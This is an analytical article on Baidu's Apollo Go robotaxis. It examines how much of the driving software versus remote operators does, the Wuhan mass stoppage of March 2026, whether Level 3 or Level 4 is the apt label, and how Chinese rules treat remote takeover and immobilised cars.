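The latest information is from November. According to 虎嗅网, local authorities told residents around the middle of the month that Apollo Go was running road tests in the Economic Development Zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial pilot service. It is unclear how this fits with the rides people had been ordering in the zone since August. Those rides may have been part of a limited trial, the service may have paused again, or the authorities may have meant a larger second phase.

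Baidu published its third-quarter results on 16 November. Yang's summary of them covers progress in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong but does not mention Wuhan. Baidu has not published the number of cars now running in Wuhan, and there is no sign that citywide service has returned.

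## Is Apollo Go truly autonomous?

People who call Apollo Go autonomous may mean that nobody from the company is in the car, that software does nearly all the driving, or that the car stays safe without remote help. Baidu's figures show that its cars have covered most of their distance without an employee on board. Software probably does most of the driving, but Baidu has not published the records that would prove it. The cars' safety when remote help fails is much more doubtful, especially since the stoppage in Wuhan.

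### What "fully driverless" counts

In its second-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported more than 350 million autonomous kilometres, of which more than 240 million (about 69%) were "fully driverless". An employee was in the car for the remaining 110 million or so.

The current share is probably higher, because the total includes years when safety drivers were still common. *百度离AI又远了一步* (三点水, 2026) gives the previous quarter's totals as 330 million kilometres overall and 220 million driverless. Both figures then rose by about 20 million, so every new kilometre may have been driverless, but if Baidu rounds each total down to the nearest 10 million, the share could be as low as about a third. The overall total has since passed 390 million, but 杨 gives no new driverless figure.

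In a filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange, Baidu (2026) reported 3.4 million "fully driverless operational rides" for the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 260,000 a week. Baidu's cumulative total of 20 million rides by February 2026, and the 23 million in Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), cover all rides since the service began, including those with a safety driver.

All of these figures depend on who was in the car, so they do not measure how much of the driving the software did. If a remote operator steers a car around a building site for ten minutes, the trip still counts as fully driverless under Baidu's definition. It is unclear whether Baidu excludes the distance that remote operators drive when it counts autonomous kilometres.

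Baidu's Robin Li told a business summit in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026 that robotaxis are roughly ten times safer than human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is...* (2026). The article gives no data or method for the comparison. Even if the number is right for Apollo Go, it measures the software and remote operators together, so the software alone could be less safe.

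### The dispute of July 2024

Apollo Go became the subject of a national debate in China in July 2024. Passengers liked the low fares and clean cars, while taxi and ride-hailing drivers feared for their livelihoods. Some social media users then claimed that the cars were not really driverless, and that people in an office were steering them remotely. In one version, each person looked after five to ten cars and took over on difficult stretches.

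If the rumour was accurate, software was still doing at least 80% of the driving by time. An operator with five cars can drive each of them for at most a fifth of the time on average, and with ten cars the limit is a tenth.

The stronger claim, that people were steering all the cars all the time, would require an operator for every moving car. Wuhan's minimum of one operator for every three cars allows this, but it would have made little commercial sense. Baidu would have had to pay for as many drivers as an ordinary taxi company, plus the cockpits and video links.

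Some people doubted the rumour because the cars drove so badly, sitting through green lights and letting one vehicle after another cut in. They expected human drivers to do better. This is weak evidence against remote driving, since a human watching the road through delayed video might also hesitate. Smith's rides in Wuhan support the doubters' argument a little, because the car became more assertive when Smith suspected remote driving.

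On 13 July, during the dispute, CGTN reported Baidu's claim that the system in its sixth-generation cars could reach Level 4, which CGTN described as operating without human intervention in most driving scenarios. However, most of the Apollo Go cars then running in Wuhan were fifth-generation models. The claim also allows for remote operators driving in the remaining scenarios, and Baidu does not seem to have supported it with a count of takeovers.

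Outside commentators spoke openly about the operators. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Chinese research body called the Deep Research Institute, told the Guangdong news site Newsgd that cars with nobody inside often had remote safety staff. In 2020, Baidu itself had shown television viewers someone driving an Apollo Go car from a cockpit. The disagreement was about how often this happened, which a leaked video of it would not have resolved.

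Even an honest figure could mislead if it measured only distance. Suppose that a car makes a 10-kilometre trip, and that an operator drives it for three minutes at 10 km/h while the software drives the rest at an average of 30 km/h. The operator covers

10 km/h × 3/60 h = 0.5 km,

which is 5% of the distance. The software needs 19 minutes for the other 9.5 kilometres, so the operator drives for 3 minutes out of 22, or about 14% of the time. Those three minutes may also be the hardest part of the trip. Baidu could truthfully say that software drove 95% of the way, and a critic could truthfully say that the car would not have arrived without a human driver.

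The best evidence would be a log of who controlled each car at each moment, checked against a log of the commands that operators sent from their cockpits. An auditor with both logs could see whether a car ever recorded automated driving while a person was steering it. Staff rosters would also help, because the number of operators on duty limits how much remote driving can happen.

Chinese law has made it more likely that such logs exist, but not that the public will see them. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists a mandatory national standard on data recorders for automated driving, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that covers remedies for people misled about a car's level of automation. The guidance also lets courts order manufacturers and operators to hand over true and complete records when needed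 to establish the cause of a crash. A lawsuit could therefore reveal the records of a particular trip, but probably not the rate of takeovers across the fleet.

### Level 3 or Level 4?

A car can drive itself 99% of the time and still depend on people for its safety. The test is whether it stays safe in the other 1% if no remote operator responds.

At Level 3, the system drives, but a human has to be ready to take over when prompted. Level 4, Baidu's label for Apollo Go, requires the system to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith points out that whether the label fits depends on what the car does if a remote driver fails to take over when requested, and that outsiders do not know this.

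Smith thinks Level 4 is the right classification if Baidu has designed the system to reach a minimal risk condition without the remote driver. In that case, the operator is a convenience for getting the passenger moving again. If the car's position or course would be unreasonably dangerous while it waits for the operator, Smith says Level 3 is arguably more accurate. The remote operator would then be doing the job of the standby driver in a Level 3 car.

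Smith applies a similar test to Waymo. If a Waymo car waiting for advice pauses in an active traffic lane in a way a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label for it too. Smith therefore bases the label on what the car does while it waits, without assuming that remote driving is worse than remote assistance.

The stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 is the best public evidence on this question, but it can be read in two ways. According to 数智研究社, the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them where they were. On this account, the cars stopped as Baidu had designed them to, without waiting for an operator to brake. A stopped car also has far less energy in a collision than one that keeps moving with a serious fault. If a stop in the lane counts as a minimal risk condition, the cars behaved as Level 4 cars should.

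The objection is that a stationary car in the middle lane of a ring road is itself a serious hazard. Other drivers ran into some of the robotaxis, and passengers could not safely walk away. On an elevated road at night, few human drivers would stop in a traffic lane if they could still drive to an exit.

If 数智研究社 is right that only the connection failed, the main question is whether the cars could still drive safely without it. If they could see the road and steer normally, they could have continued to a safer place, and stopping in the lane exposed people to an avoidable risk. If they could not drive safely without the connection, the claim that they do not depend on remote systems is false.

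Stopping at once would be easier to excuse if a bad software update had disabled the driving system itself, because a car might then have had no better option. This remains possible, since the cause has not been published.

The mass stoppage does not show that people were driving the cars beforehand. A car steered by a remote operator has to stop when the link fails, but so does a self-driving car programmed to stop whenever it loses contact. The second explanation is more likely for most of the cars, since around 100 stopped and operators are unlikely to have been driving all of them at that moment.

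Local driving habits also affect which stops are acceptable. The pickup points in active lanes surprised Smith, who thought they might be consistent with how people use roads in China. Other drivers may expect a short stop on a slow city street and be able to steer around it. The same stop on an elevated expressway is much more dangerous, and the danger grows the longer it lasts. The number of stopped cars also matters, because a hundred stationary robotaxis can block the roads that rescuers need, while one may be a tolerable result of a rare fault.

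The levels describe what a system is designed to do, so one evening's failures can't settle Apollo Go's classification. A Level 4 system that malfunctions is still Level 4. But if the cars were designed to stop in live traffic when they lost their connection, then under Smith's test Level 3 looks like the better label for Apollo Go on roads like Wuhan's ring roads. This applies to the system as it worked in March 2026, and Baidu may have changed it since.

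### What regulators demand

Chinese regulators accept that remote staff play a part in driverless services. Their rules vary widely in legal force, and some apply only in one city or only to tests and demonstrations.

| Rule | Legal status in early December 2026 | What it covers here |
|---|---|---|
| National standard GB 44721-2026 | Mandatory, but not in force until 1 July 2027 | Safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems |
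| June 2026 draft of that standard | A draft, since replaced by the issued standard | Lost communication and failed remote assistance |
| Revised Road Traffic Safety Law | A draft after its first reading | Responsibility while the automated system is driving |
| Chongqing's regulations on connected vehicles | Binding in the city since 1 November 2026 | Remote safety officers and remote takeover |
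| Shanghai's testing and demonstration measures | In force in the city since 30 October 2026, for tests and demonstrations | Cars that become immobilised |
| Wuhan's licence conditions | In force in July 2024; current conditions unclear | Supervision in the car or from outside |

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry presented it the following week. Companies will have to manage safety throughout a vehicle's life, from design to operation on the road, and carry out simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment, as Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*.

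According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. This general benchmark is directly relevant to Wuhan, because such a driver would not stop in the middle lane of a ring road when a phone lost its signal. If inspectors apply the benchmark this way, a car that stops in traffic when it loses its connection should fail.

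The draft standard completed on 16 June also included a more specific rule. According to 数智研究社, it required the automated driving system to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance itself, with a reasonable control strategy, and not to leave the problem to remote staff. Smith's argument depends on almost exactly this condition. But neither Cheng nor the guide mentions the rule when describing the issued standard, so it is confirmed only for the draft. The draft wording also doesn't specify whether stopping in a traffic lane is "reasonable".

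Inspections could provide an answer. Inspectors will review each company's safety file and then run confirmation tests, for which the standard relies on separate test methods for tracks, public roads and simulation. Cutting a car's mobile connection in simulated motorway traffic would show whether the car leaves its lane or stops in it, but it is unclear whether the tests will include this.

The label will matter more once the standard applies. Cheng writes that manufacturers must equip Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready and able to take over. If regulators treated Apollo Go as Level 3 with a remote standby driver, the equivalent would be a continuous check that an operator is free, alert and connected to the car. It is uncertain how the standard will affect cars already running under testing and demonstration permits.

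Wuhan's conditions were simpler. In July 2024, a car needed either a safety operator behind the wheel or remote supervision, according to *Baidu testing its 500 'robotaxis' in Wuhan* (Lee, 2024). Pregnant women, infants and people over 70 could not ride in the driverless cars. Lee does not say whether the city or Baidu set this restriction. It would make sense as a precaution, since passengers may have to get out of a stopped car on their own.

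Chongqing, where Apollo Go also operates, has gone further and put remote takeover into local legislation. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes the legislation's 47 articles, which cover testing, demonstrations and operation, with rules on remote safety officers, software updates, data recording and crash investigations. Article 46 expressly includes a safety officer taking over a vehicle through a cloud platform. The article is second to last, where Chinese laws often place definitions, so it probably defines remote takeover rather than requiring companies to provide it. It still shows that the city considers remote driving a legitimate part of a driverless service.

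Article 15 of Shanghai's measures covers cases where remote help is not enough. If a driverless test or demonstration car becomes immobilised, it must make a minimal-risk response, and the company must dispatch staff to it within 15 minutes. Companies therefore need people near the cars as well as in the remote centre. The guide's wording leaves some doubt about whether staff must arrive within 15 minutes or only set out.

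The difference would be large in a mass failure. If staff only have to set out by the deadline, a company could send each crew towards several cars and still comply. If they have to arrive by then, a company with 100 stopped cars spread across a city would need close to 100 crews, each within a 15-minute drive of a car. Some passengers in Wuhan waited far longer than 15 minutes. Shanghai also requires companies to suspend activity immediately and report to the authorities after certain serious crashes and other events.

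The revised Road Traffic Safety Law could eventually matter more than the local rules because it would apply nationwide and assign responsibility. The national legislature published the draft for comment on 28 August 2026. Under Article 95, an automated vehicle performs the whole driving task in place of the driver within its design conditions. When its automated function is inactive, the law would treat it like any other vehicle.

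Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated function was active, unless it could prove that the function was not involved. Remote driving presumably switches that function off. If so, the manufacturer would be responsible if the software ran a red light, but the ordinary rules for drivers would apply if a remote operator did. The guide's summary of the draft does not mention remote drivers, so it is unclear whether the operator, Baidu or both would be liable for the operator's violations. Investigators would need to know exactly when the operator took over and when the software resumed driving.
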